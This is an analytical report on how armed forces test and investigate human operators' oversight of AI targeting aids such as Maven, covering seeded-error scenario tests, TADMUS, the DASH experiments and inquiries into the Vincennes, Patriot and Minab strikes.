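A seeded error is a fair test of the team only if the team could have found it. Experts who haven't seen the answer key should therefore try the scenario first, with the same screens and time limits. If none of them can find the error, the system may have a serious fault, but the scenario can't be used to judge the team.

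The team also needs the power to reject targets. A "reject" button is of little use if operators expect a reprimand for pressing it. Testers can have someone play a senior officer who demands quick approval of a doubtful target, then compare the team's decisions with the ones it makes on similar targets without that pressure.

### One test from briefing to scoring

Suppose a force wants to test software that nominates missile launchers in a port as targets. It recruits 12 teams, each with an imagery analyst, an operator, a legal adviser and a commander who approves targets. A 45-minute briefing covers the intelligence, the software's known weaknesses and the rules of engagement, which forbid strikes within 200 metres of a medical site. Participants learn that the software makes mistakes, but not how often. They also learn that any team member may stop an approval. The teams then do a practice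 run.

Each team then reviews 100 nominations in four hours, or one every 2.4 minutes on average, though they arrive in bursts. Ten are wrong:

| Seeded error | Number per team | Evidence within the team's reach |
|---|---|---|
| A refrigerated lorry that resembles a launcher | 3 | A sharper image, on request |
| A launcher that left after the drone filmed it | 3 | A newer satellite picture |
| A launcher 100 metres from a clinic that opened last week | 2 | The updated list of medical sites |
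| An ordinary warehouse, with two "sources" that share one origin | 2 | The page that lists the sources |

Another 15 nominations look doubtful but are right. After two hours, the video feed freezes for 20 minutes. Later, an ambulance stops beside a target the team has approved, while the simulated munition is in the air and the team can still call it off.

Role players at headquarters read from a script, so every team hears the same words at the same moment. The US Navy used this method in its research programme on Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). Johnston, Paris and Smith report in *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training* that getting observers to score teams consistently was a major difficulty. The researchers redesigned the scoring sheet, had the observers agree on how to judge each stage, and gave them a notebook of criteria.

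In the port test, raters use the software's log and recordings of the team's conversations to establish who noticed each error, whom they told and who made the decision. Suppose an analyst says the launcher has gone and the commander approves the strike anyway. The log contains only the approval, so without the recordings raters couldn't distinguish this team from one that noticed nothing. More training in reading images wouldn't help this team, because the analyst had already noticed the error.

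The force decides before the test what will count as failure:

- the teams together approve more than 6 of the 120 wrong nominations
- four or more teams approve the same kind of error
- the teams reject more than 10% of the right nominations
- a commander approves a target without answering a colleague's correct objection
- more than one team fails to call off the strike beside the ambulance.

The limit is six because teams that really approved 10% of wrong nominations would approve six or fewer out of 120 only about 4% of the time. A pass is therefore fairly good evidence that the true rate is below 10%. The calculation again assumes independent decisions, so the second condition guards against a confusing screen that misleads several teams in the same way.

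A supervised weapon needs a different scenario. If a ship's crew can veto automatic attacks, the testers should include an airliner that the system mislabels as a missile without giving any warning. They would count how often the crew stops that attack and how often it stops a justified one.

Testers can plant only the errors they have thought of. Wood (2023), in *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?*, recalls that six F-22 fighters lost their navigation and part of their communications in 2007 when they crossed the International Date Line. Some free play, in which an opposing team tries to deceive the software however it likes, may expose failures the testers did not script.

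### When errors are rare

In the port test, one nomination in ten is wrong, which may be a far higher error rate than in service. If only 1% were wrong, a test would need about 2,000 nominations to include 20 errors, which would take one team 80 hours at 2.4 minutes each. Raising the error rate to 10% cuts this to 200 nominations and eight hours, but a team that keeps finding errors will probably look harder for the next one.

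Research on visual search shows that people can miss a much larger share of targets when targets are rare. In an experiment that Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner published in *Nature* in 2005, people looked for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled luggage X-rays. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when 10% did and 30% when only 1% did. A test with tools in 10% of the pictures would therefore have found only about half the miss rate at 1%.

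Experienced professionals show the effect too. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe reported in 2013 that radiologists missed 30% of cancers in mammograms that the researchers had added to their ordinary screening work, where cancer was rare, but only 12% in a laboratory set in which half the cases had cancer. Reviewing nominations differs somewhat, because the software has already picked out the object and the reviewer is looking for a reason to doubt it. The effect could be larger or smaller there, but there is no obvious reason to expect it to disappear.

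Testers can reduce the problem by pooling teams. If 12 teams share the 2,000 nominations, each reviews about 167 in under seven hours. The pooled results give a rough miss rate for the force at a realistic frequency of errors. Testers can't use them to certify any one team, since each would encounter only one or two errors.

The force can also run the test at two error rates. If teams miss 10% of errors when one in ten nominations is wrong and 18% when one in fifty is wrong, the force knows that the first figure is too optimistic for service. It still has to guess how many errors teams would miss if only one in a hundred nominations were wrong.

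Airports spread seeded errors over months of ordinary work, using software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-rays of real bags and notifies the screener afterwards. A targeting unit that handles 100 nominations a day could add one false nomination daily and collect 20 results in 20 days. This would be more dangerous than the airport test because an approved false target could lead to a real strike. The unit would need a reliable way to keep seeded nominations from reaching any weapon, or it could confine the method to replays of old missions.

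Training may also help. Wolfe and other researchers found in 2007 that short blocks with frequent targets and immediate feedback reduced misses afterward. People mostly became more willing to report a target, so they also raised more false alarms, which in a targeting team would be needless rejections.

### The Navy's research on decisions under stress

The US Navy began the TADMUS programme after the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) Decision Support System* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes the errors experienced officers made in difficult air-defence scenarios with the displays then in use. Officers confused track 7003 with track 7033, remembered a descending aircraft as climbing, and kept their first judgement of a track despite new information. Some judged a track by old intelligence or by what a similar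 track had done.

The researchers built an additional display to address these problems. It plotted each track's past height and distance, and listed the evidence for and against treating the track as a threat, along with the assumptions behind that judgement. Officers wanted to know how old each alert was, so a later version showed that instead of the time the alert had occurred.

Eight expert teams tried an early version of the display. Each team ran two scenarios with it and two without, in varying order. The scenarios included many targets and some highly ambiguous tracks. At set times, the researchers asked the officers which tracks mattered most and compared their answers with those of five independent experts. With the display, teams identified significantly more of the critical tracks early and midway through a scenario, but not late, perhaps because the important tracks had become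 obvious by then. Teams using the display also took more of the required defensive actions in time.

The officers rated the list of evidence highly as a way to avoid attacks on friendly or neutral aircraft, but Morrison and colleagues did not report how many such aircraft the teams attacked with and without the display. Better awareness of the important tracks should help prevent these mistakes, but a crew that acts sooner against threats may also act sooner against an airliner it has mistaken for one.

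The final experiment, reported in *Application of Cognitive Load Theory* (Johnston, Fiore and colleagues, 2002), combined the display with training. Ninety-six naval officers formed 16 six-person teams, and every team worked through four 30-minute scenarios. Eight teams received training in decision-making and teamwork, plus the display for their two most senior members. The other eight received neither. Raters who didn't know which group a team belonged to scored its actions from transcripts, and two raters agreed 97% of the time on average.

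Johnston and colleagues reported an efficiency score for each officer, which rises with the team's performance and falls with the workload that the officer reported:

efficiency = (performance − workload) ÷ √2

Both quantities are in standard deviations from the average. The two senior officers averaged about +0.20 with the display and training and −0.32 without. The other four averaged −0.05 with them and +0.08 without.

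All six members of a team had the same performance score, so this contrast between senior officers and the rest comes entirely from how hard they said they had worked. The display and training seem to have made the senior officers' job feel easier relative to their colleagues', which is useful but doesn't show that they made better decisions or caught more mistakes.

The results on timing are more informative about performance. The two groups had nearly the same efficiency for actions that were correct and on time (0.01 and −0.05), but the trained teams did better for actions that were correct but late (0.14 against −0.18). Johnston and colleagues conclude that the trained teams worked more deliberately and performed better. The evidence is modest, because the difference between the on-time and late results was not statistically significant and the researchers couldn't assign officers to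 the groups at random. Correct actions are also of little use if they come after a missile has arrived.

TADMUS is the best model here for building a scenario test because it used complete teams, scripted events and blind scoring. It is less useful as evidence about automation bias, because its designers deliberately left most of the judgement to the officers and its experiments did not measure whether officers caught a machine's wrong recommendations.

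### The Air Force's sprints with AI

Since 2025 the US Air Force has run two-week experiments in Las Vegas called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Companies build AI tools for a particular planning task, and military battle managers use them in simulated missions. The first made staff decisions seven times faster, as Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* reports. The Air Force has published more about the next three:

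| Experiment | Speed | Quality of the options |
|---|---|---|
| DASH 2, July 2025 | About 8 seconds for the software, 16 minutes for people | Software about as accurate as people; one tool about 70% valid |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Under a minute for the software, about 19 minutes for people | 97% valid for the best tool, 48% for people |
| MASH, May 2026 | Five or six tasks in the time of one | Said to have improved, without a figure |

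In DASH 2, the software matched weapons to targets. Henley's official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, describes a final comparison of teams with and without the software that measured speed, quantity and quality. That is the right comparison, but Henley gives no quality score for either group. The validity figures cover the software's recommendations, not the decisions people made with them.

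Even the speed figures are hard to reconcile. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Major General Robert Claude gave the times shown in the table, which make the software 120 times faster. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, spoke of a sixteen-fold gain. The two figures may cover different parts of the work.

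In Claude's example of a bad option, the software recommended a weapon with an infrared sensor in cloudy weather. An operator who knows the weapon would probably catch this, given time to look. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 options for about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. If 70% of 300 options are valid, 90 are not. Because the tools ranked their options, the important figure would be the share of the top few that were wrong but operators still chose.

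For DASH 3, the tools planned whole missions, including routes, fuel and supporting aircraft. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* gives the results as 97% for the tools and 48% for people. The test conditions explain part of the gap. Ohlund told Breaking Defense (*Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*, 2026) that the organisers had deliberately given people unfamiliar problems under stress, including one about a drifting naval vessel. The human planners worked with unclassified substitutes for their usual data and had about 20 pages to absorb beforehand, while the company behind the best tool had reformatted all its data first. People under pressure also tend to forget what they have read, which gives software a real advantage, but a crew on its usual task might do much better than 48%.

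The 97% figure also doesn't measure what happens to the other 3%. A team that normally writes valid plans only 48% of the time in these conditions may struggle to recognise an invalid plan from the software. One participant said trust grew because some outputs were "about 80% solutions" that people could build on. To test whether that trust was justified, the organisers would have to mix invalid plans into the tool's output and count how many the operators repaired or rejected.

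MASH, the "multi-decision" version, linked three kinds of tool. The first proposed actions against a target, the second matched weapons to those actions, and the third built the full plan. Errors can accumulate across linked tools. If each step is right 97% of the time and the errors are independent, all three are right 91% of the time. At 90% per step, this falls to 73%. An operator who checks only the final plan may not be able to tell which step went wrong.

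*Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) reports that one captain's team, which had needed 50 minutes to an hour for a single task a week earlier, could finish five or six with the tool. Some of that gain may come from a week's practice. The participants also evaluated the AI by looking for faults in its logic, while developers sat behind them and made changes. This is a good way to improve software, but people whose job is to find faults will be more watchful than a crew on an ordinary shift. Ohlund said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* that the analysis was still under way and early trends showed faster decisions.

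The scenarios are becoming more realistic. Henley reports in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that the organisers changed the rules of engagement during the mission in the July 2026 sprint. Ohlund plans to set problems with no perfect answer in future. Such problems suit training in judgement, but a test of how well operators catch errors also needs some cases with an agreed right answer. None of the published results from DASH 2 onwards includes a count of the wrong recommendations that operators caught.

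### Exercises with Maven

The Maven Smart System combines data from many sensors and helps soldiers find targets. The US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps developed its use in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, which began in late 2020, and US forces have since used the system in the war against Iran. *Building the Tech Coalition*, a case study from Georgetown University's CSET, presents the exercises as an example of soldiers and software companies improving a system together.

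In October 2021, participants in the Army's Scarlet Dragon exercise searched 7,200 square kilometres between Virginia and Georgia and dropped two guided bombs on practice targets. The corps commander said AI had greatly increased the scale, speed and accuracy of targeting, according to C4ISRNET's *Army's Scarlet Dragon uses AI with Navy, Air Force and Marine assets* (2021). An Army colonel said the time per decision had fallen from as much as five hours to one and accuracy had improved, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that month.

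Dropping live bombs in an exercise tests whether the whole process works, from satellite picture to impact. It is a weak test of the soldiers who approve targets, because objects on a practice range are put there to be bombed. To test whether soldiers reject bad targets, the organisers would have to include objects that the software nominates but the soldiers should leave alone.

The number of soldiers also matters. Kahn and colleagues cite a comparison in which 20 people using Maven performed about as well as a targeting cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. By then the corps had a more ambitious aim, which Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* describes as 1,000 targets an hour for small teams. If 20 people divided 1,000 targets and did nothing else, each would have 72 seconds per target. That might be enough time to judge a clear image of a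 tank in a field, but hardly enough to request newer footage.

The Scarlet Dragon series continued in December 2025, when soldiers, airmen, marines and companies used Maven to share targeting data while they tested drones and counter-drone defences (St Clair, 2025, *Scarlet Dragon links military, industry to test artificial intelligence for warfighters*). Public accounts of the series mostly concern speed, scale and cooperation. There appears to be no public figure for how many wrong target nominations soldiers received, or how many of those they approved.

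### What the Pentagon asks of testers

US law defines an operational test as a field test under realistic combat conditions to determine whether a weapon is effective and suitable for typical military users. The definition makes ordinary crews part of the test, but it doesn't require testers to give them wrong recommendations.

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees such tests. In DOT&E's *Survey Pre-Testing and Administration in OT&E* (2017), the director complained of routinely seeing test plans that didn't say which users would answer surveys or under what conditions. Without those details, readers can't tell whether a high trust rating came from a busy operator or from an engineer at a quiet desk. The director also told testers to be specific about what each survey measured. DOT&E issued newer guidance on human-system interaction in 2019. Better surveys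 would help, but even a well-run survey doesn't measure how many errors operators catch.

For autonomous weapons, the most detailed recent advice is the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025). It recommends realistic simulations, deliberate attempts to make the system fail, and task-by-task certification. It describes the department's measures of how people and autonomous systems work together as "not yet comprehensive or mature". The guidebook is not a directive, and it excludes decision aids that don't physically act, such as Maven's target recommendations. The separate guidebook on AI-enabled systems covers trust in such software.

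The Department of Defense's older *DoD Instruction 5000.89, Test and Evaluation* (2020) comes closer to a scenario test. It calls for actual operators to carry out complete scenarios in a controlled environment during development, so that testers can collect data on how they use the system. This clause applies to business systems, the software that runs the department's administration, but testers could usefully apply it to software that recommends targets.

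In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a cut that roughly halved DOT&E, to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. The armed services run most operational tests themselves, so the tests can continue, but the cut left fewer people outside the services to review the plans, watch the tests and report to Congress. An outside reviewer might notice that a plan times operators but never gives them a wrong target, and a smaller office has less time to look for such weaknesses. The order came just before the services began to publish results from their new AI experiments.

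### Why so little is public

Armed forces have a good reason to keep some results secret, since a list of the objects that deceive targeting software would help an enemy build decoys. Another reason is to avoid embarrassment. In June 2023 newspapers reported that an AI drone had "killed" its operator in an Air Force simulation. No such simulation had taken place, but critics continued to cite the story after the correction. Wood argues that if every reported failure leads to calls to abandon the project, developers will hide failures instead of fixing them.

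That is a fair warning to critics, but if a force publishes only speed figures, outsiders can't tell a careful team from one that approves everything quickly. The force could also publish how many seeded errors its teams faced, how common those errors were and what share the teams approved, without revealing what fooled the software.

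## Investigations of real engagements

Armed forces publish few test results, so much of the public evidence about operators in combat comes from inquiries into attacks that went wrong. Investigators start from a known mistake and work backwards. Testers can learn from an inquiry only if it separates what the operators believed about the system, what the display showed, how much time and authority people had, and what the data contained. Confusing these causes leads to the wrong remedy, such as retraining a crew whose screen lacked the number they needed.

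### The USS *Vincennes*

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The airliner was climbing on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai. The cruiser's crew thought it was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards them, although the ship's Aegis air-defence system had measured its height correctly.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compared the crew's testimony with the ship's data recordings. Shortly before the captain fired, a sailor who monitored air tracks began reporting that the aircraft was descending, although the sailor's own console must have shown it climbing. The senior anti-air officer passed the report to the captain without checking the read-out in front of him, and later testified that he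 "had no reason to doubt" his colleagues.

General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the most likely explanation was what two Navy medical officers called "scenario fulfillment". A person who is certain of an attack may reject or misread information that doesn't fit that belief, especially when tired and under stress.

The inquiry's evidence only loosely fits the bias against automation that Kahn and colleagues see in an Aegis case. The anti-air officer never looked at the machine's reading, so he didn't reject it in favor of his colleague's report. This resembles weak automation bias, except that he relied on a colleague instead of a machine. Telling him to trust Aegis more would have helped less than a rule against passing on a change of altitude without first reading the number.

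An earlier mistake did involve how the equipment worked. One operator used a device that prompts aircraft to send an identifying signal and picks up replies from a chosen range. The operator had set it to the area of Bandar Abbas airfield, which military aircraft also used. To follow an aircraft as it flies away, the operator has to move the setting by hand. The device registered, only once or twice, a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. The code perhaps came from an aircraft on the ground, and the ship's main radar system never picked it up. But the operator announced an F-14, and the crew's air-defence team believed it from then on.

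The captain's display made both errors harder to catch. Large screens showed him each track's position, course, speed and label, but they couldn't show live altitude. He had also set his screen to follow a group of Iranian gunboats the ship was fighting, so he relied on spoken reports about the aircraft. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended studying a way to show "ascending" or "descending" on the large screen and to make vital data stand out.

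The crew decided to fire seven minutes and five seconds after first detecting the airliner, and the captain had less than a minute once it came within about ten miles. Meanwhile, one of the ship's guns had jammed, and the ship heeled over in a hard turn at 30 knots. The captain had also moved his best air-defence officer to a seat beside him, which left an inexperienced officer in that officer's usual position and removed a check on the reports.

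When the findings leaked, Time's *blaming men not machines* reported that blame had fallen on the operators and not on Aegis. That is fair as far as the altitude data goes, but it would be a poor guide for a tester, because the faults call for different tests:

- A knowledge test could have asked whether the identification device follows a track automatically.
- A task analysis would have found that the captain needed to know whether an aircraft was climbing, and that his screen didn't show it.
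- A SAGAT freeze could have asked each officer whether the aircraft was climbing or descending.
- In a scenario test, a role player could have called out "descending" while the consoles showed a climb, and the testers could have counted who checked.

A crew might pass all of these tests on a quiet day, so the last two should be run during a simulated battle with gunboats. The Navy's TADMUS programme later studied officers under similar pressure.

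The recordings were essential to the inquiry because they showed that the reported descent did not happen. Three other crew members supported the report, though perhaps not independently, so without the recordings the investigators would have had four witnesses to a descent.

Even with the recordings, senior officers disagreed about what had caused the decision to fire. Crist thought the false report of a dive might have been pivotal. Crowe thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, because an aircraft at the airliner's true height could still have attacked, and the airliner hadn't answered the ship's warnings. Crist issued a letter of censure to the anti-air officer, but the defence secretary had it withdrawn after Crowe advised against it.

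### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On the *Vincennes*, operators overlooked correct data. In the 2003 Iraq war, Patriot crews accepted wrong labels from their system, which classified a British Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars and a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. The crews shot down both aircraft, killing three aircrew.

*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) describes what the US Army Research Laboratory learned from examining the two cases. A general at the Army's air-defence centre had asked for help because he saw a lack of vigilance among operators and an "absolute trust in automation". Laboratory staff read the reports of the boards of inquiry, interviewed people who knew the system and watched crews train.

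Investigators traced the crews' trust in Patriot back to the Army, and by their account the operators largely did what it had taught them to do. Patriot's apparent success against Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War had encouraged a culture of reacting quickly, firing early and trusting the system without question. Users believed that it wouldn't confuse aircraft with missiles. The boards criticised the use of rote drills in training, and Hawley adds that the Army tended to put inexperienced people in key positions.

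The Army's operational tests had already shown that Patriot could misclassify aircraft. Developers didn't fully fix the problem in later software, and the information didn't reach operator training or battle procedures. Better software testing would therefore have made little difference. The Army needed someone to turn each failure found in trials into a simulator case and a simple question for operators, such as "Can the system label a friendly aircraft as a missile?"

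The data and the display also had faults. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, found that the signals by which friendly aircraft identify themselves had worked very poorly, as they had in many exercises. Links between air-defence systems were so weak that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". The board judged that the displays, software and largely automatic way of operating suited a heavy missile attack, so they were a poor match for a war with nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles and about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft.

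How far to trust a label depends on the mix of friends and enemies, as it does with the identification light on a soldier's rifle. Suppose the software recognises every real missile and mistakes one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, which makes about four false labels in 41,000 flights. If the enemy fired 400 missiles, 99% of the missile labels would be right, but if it fired only nine, nearly a third would be wrong.

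Raytheon, which builds the Patriot, said the Defense Science Board's report confirmed that the system had performed as designed, according to SpaceNews. The criticism can still be right, because a system can work as designed in conditions its design doesn't suit. Testers could have exposed the mismatch using a long scenario with many friendly aircraft, a few real missiles and one aircraft that the system mislabels as a missile. The board recommended training on similarly confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises".

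*Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003) reports that an Army briefing after the shootdowns advised crews to operate the system manually. Manual operation gives operators the authority to stop an attack, but people also made the decision to fire aboard the *Vincennes*. Operators also need information that contradicts a wrong label and time to use it.

### The strike on a school in Minab

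On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two US Tomahawk missiles hit Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in the southern town of Minab. The school stood beside a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Amnesty International puts the death toll at 156, including 120 children. According to Straight Arrow News, Iranian state media reported that at least 168 children and 14 teachers died, or 182 people in all. Bloomberg reported more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children.

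President Trump at first suggested that Iran was responsible for the airstrike on the Iranian school. NPR later confirmed that a preliminary Pentagon investigation had found the United States responsible (WBOI, *New report details airstrike on Iranian school*, 2026). A fuller investigation began in March, and its findings reached Central Command in April. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* relayed Bloomberg's reporting that officials intended to withhold the report until after the midterm elections at the earliest. Both houses of Congress had added provisions to draft defence bills to force its release. By early December 2026, the Pentagon did not appear to have published it.

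The public account therefore depends mostly on unnamed officials who spoke to CNN and Bloomberg. Outsiders can't check the officials' statements against the system's logs the way the *Vincennes* investigators checked testimony against recordings.

The targeting record still described the school as part of the military compound. This had been true in 2013, but by 2016 satellite images showed a fence between the two and a separate entrance to the school. An image from 2018 showed a football pitch and play markings. CNN's sources said that much of the intelligence for the war's first targets was more than ten years old. Aydogan, summarizing CNN's findings, reports that analysts had updated mobile and more threatening targets first and hadn't reached every fixed site before the strikes began.

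Bloomberg's account, carried by the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, says at least one analyst noticed the change and recorded it as early as 2019, but in a system that wasn't connected to the main military intelligence database. The people who drew up the target list worked from that database, so they wouldn't have found the correct information there.

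CNN reported that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained warnings that some Iranian records were out of date and needed checking. No public account describes what the warnings looked like, how many there were, or which officers saw the one for Minab. A prominent alert on the school's own record would be very different from a general notice on hundreds of records.

Three sources told CNN that senior commanders approved strikes despite the warnings. Two of them said the commanders did so for "expediency", in the rush to provide targets at the start of the war, and that this contributed directly to the school strike. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Bloomberg's sources said that staff used the Maven Smart System to prepare the target lists, and that work that had taken hours in past conflicts took several minutes.

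The Pentagon had also cut the teams that assess risks to civilians. Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one, and it did not review the Minab site. Officials told Bloomberg that such reviews had become routine, though not compulsory. It's unclear whether a review would have raised doubts about the school.

**Beliefs about the system.** The officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag old information or inconsistencies in the intelligence on a target. Nobody has publicly explained why they expected this. If the officials are right, a lack of alerts would have looked to these staff like evidence that the intelligence was sound. Approving a target for that reason would be an omission error.

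The CNN and Bloomberg accounts may describe different people at different stages, which would explain why commanders ignored warnings in one and no warning appeared in the other. The commanders may have overridden warnings on the target-development platform, while staff in Maven received the approved record without the warnings. Or some staff may have seen the warnings and assumed that Maven had checked the records. In the first case, the warning would need to stay with the record as it moves between systems. In the second, staff would need to know what Maven checks.

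### Was Maven to blame?

In March, Albergotti (2026) argued in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that the people who collect intelligence and maintain target lists were at fault. Early speculation had blamed AI for choosing the school. Former military officials told him that the compound would have been on a list built over decades. Reviewers would have checked it again in the last day or two before the strike, but without comparing old and new images they had little reason to doubt the record. Albergotti thought AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because it can process far more information and even an internet search might have found the school.

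Later reporting supports the first part of this argument. Nobody has produced evidence that image-recognition software mistook the school for a military building. People had classified the site years earlier, and the wrong classification went into Maven along with the other potential targets. The site then became one of the recommended targets for the first day.

Even if people and databases were at fault, Maven may still have contributed to the strike, because the way people used it could have made the old mistake harder to notice. An officer who spends hours compiling a list has more chances to notice an odd record than one who receives the list in minutes. Albergotti's claim that AI would probably have caught the mistake also depends on someone requesting a check. His sources said reviewers who noticed an anomaly could request an automated comparison of satellite images, but it was unclear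 whether anyone had done so for Minab.

Palantir, which makes Maven, told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". A spokesperson added that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with the company's contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the data, but said that users' understanding of tools such as Maven often comes to differ from the contract's terms. Testers should be more concerned with what users understand. If half the staff think the software checks the age of records, when under the contract it doesn't, the force has a training problem whoever is legally responsible.

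After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions had already caught some anomalies. Staff's belief that Maven would flag old records reportedly contributed to the strike. The new functions are useful, but they could strengthen that belief because it will now sometimes be correct. The force therefore needs to measure how many bad records the functions miss and tell users the figure.

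The United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime, and said that the failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". The Pentagon declined to comment on the mission's report. Under the standard in the Galić judgment, a criminal case could depend on whether a particular commander saw a warning about this record, which the public accounts don't establish.

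### Tests for the reported faults

No single test would have covered everything that reportedly went wrong at Minab.

| Reported fault | Kind of cause | Test that could have exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| The record was years out of date | Data | Check a random sample of target records against new images |
| The analyst's note was in an unconnected system | Data | Plant a correction in one system and see whether it reaches the commander |
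| Staff expected Maven to flag old data | Belief | Ask users what Maven checks, then give them an old record without a flag |
| Commanders approved targets despite warnings | Time and authority | Run a scenario with old records, a tight deadline and pressure from above |
| Nobody reviewed the risk to civilians | Time and authority | Run the same scenario with and without a civilian-harm team |

The planted correction would take little effort and might reveal the most. Testers could use an analyst's tools to record in 20 training files that a building has become a school or a clinic. They would then ask the team that approves targets what each building is. If the team had learned of only three changes, the force would find out before a war that its systems lose most corrections. More training for operators wouldn't help, because they can't act on a note they have no way of seeing.

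A usability session could show how easily users notice the age warnings, but not what commanders do about them when a superior wants 1,000 targets by the next morning. If commanders were too senior to take part in the scenario test, the test would miss the decision that CNN's sources said contributed directly to the strike.

### Earlier strikes with Maven

Investigators can examine the role of software only if they know that someone used it. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars (Shabibi, 2026), reports that Maven's image recognition detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander called in an attack. A Syrian farm worker named Barakat said the attack killed his two friends and blew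 off his right arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. Maven's role became public only in 2026, in a book by the journalist Katrina Manson.

Central Command spoke more openly about its early 2024 strikes in Iraq and Syria. Its chief technology officer said that Maven had helped identify the targets, which Airwars describes as the first such public statement about individual US strikes. The Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty, whom Airwars identified as a 20-year-old student. The admission doesn't show whether Maven contributed to the death. Maven may have identified the target correctly, and planners may have misjudged the danger to people nearby.

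Shabibi also tried to study many strikes at once. The US military introduced Maven's image recognition in Somalia in December 2017, according to Manson, and Airwars compared the two years before with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures:

| Alleged US strikes in Somalia | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
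|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths correspond to the larger number of strikes, and 19 to a higher death rate per strike. At the earlier rate of about 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. Maven could still have contributed to the deaths from additional strikes, since one of its purposes was to find more targets faster.

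The change in the share of strikes that harmed civilians is weaker evidence. The published fractions correspond to about 9 of 64 strikes before and at least 31 of 153 after. Even if the underlying risk had stayed the same, chance would produce a gap this large between the two shares roughly a quarter of the time.

Other changes at about the same time could each have raised civilian deaths without AI. Shortly before Maven arrived, the Trump administration declared part of Somalia an area of active hostilities. It loosened a rule that had required near certainty that civilians would be safe, and let lower-ranking officers approve strikes. The military also relied more on contractors.

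The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes involved AI, so Airwars couldn't compare strikes with and without it. Shabibi's Intercept article, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, acknowledges that other factors contributed and says there is no evidence for advocates' claims that Maven reduced harm. The figures support that conclusion, but they don't show whether Maven caused the increase or what operators understood. To study operators' understanding, researchers would need records of each nomination showing who reviewed it, what they checked and whether they rejected it.

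### Rates, uneventful uses and hindsight

Even an excellent inquiry can't show how often operators make the mistake it examines. Hawley's laboratory called the Patriot's record unacceptable because two of 11 engagements by US units, or 18%, had destroyed friendly aircraft. The same two shootdowns put the risk to a coalition flight at about one in 20,000. Neither figure shows how often the software mislabelled an aircraft or how often crews noticed. Investigators who study only shootdowns can't tell whether crews rejected 50 wrong labels and accepted two, which would make their checks imperfect but valuable, or accepted the only two wrong labels they ever saw, which would make the checks useless.

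Investigations also miss uneventful uses, because nobody investigates an attack on a target that turns out to be military. Suppose commanders approve 300 targets despite a warning that the records are old, and three of the sites have become civilian buildings. Investigators look into the three disasters and find an ignored warning in each, but they don't see the other 297 ignored warnings. Without that number, they can't tell commanders that a target with this warning has a 1% chance of being a civilian building, and commanders who have ignored dozens of warnings without harm may think the chance is zero.

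A force could fill this gap by investigating a random sample of approvals, including ones that went well, instead of waiting for a death. For each, reviewers would find out what the operator knew and looked at. They would also collect cases in which someone stopped a wrong attack. These cases show which checks work, but they rarely lead to an inquiry because they cause no damage.

Hindsight distorts the search for causes. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that people who know how an event turned out overestimate how predictable it was. The laboratory set out to explain how the Patriot community had reached a point where the shootdowns were, in Hawley's words, "almost inevitable". Its model of the causes is plausible, but with luck the Army could have had the same culture, training and software without the shootdowns. The Defense Science Board was more cautious, noting that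 there was often too little data to establish exactly what had failed.

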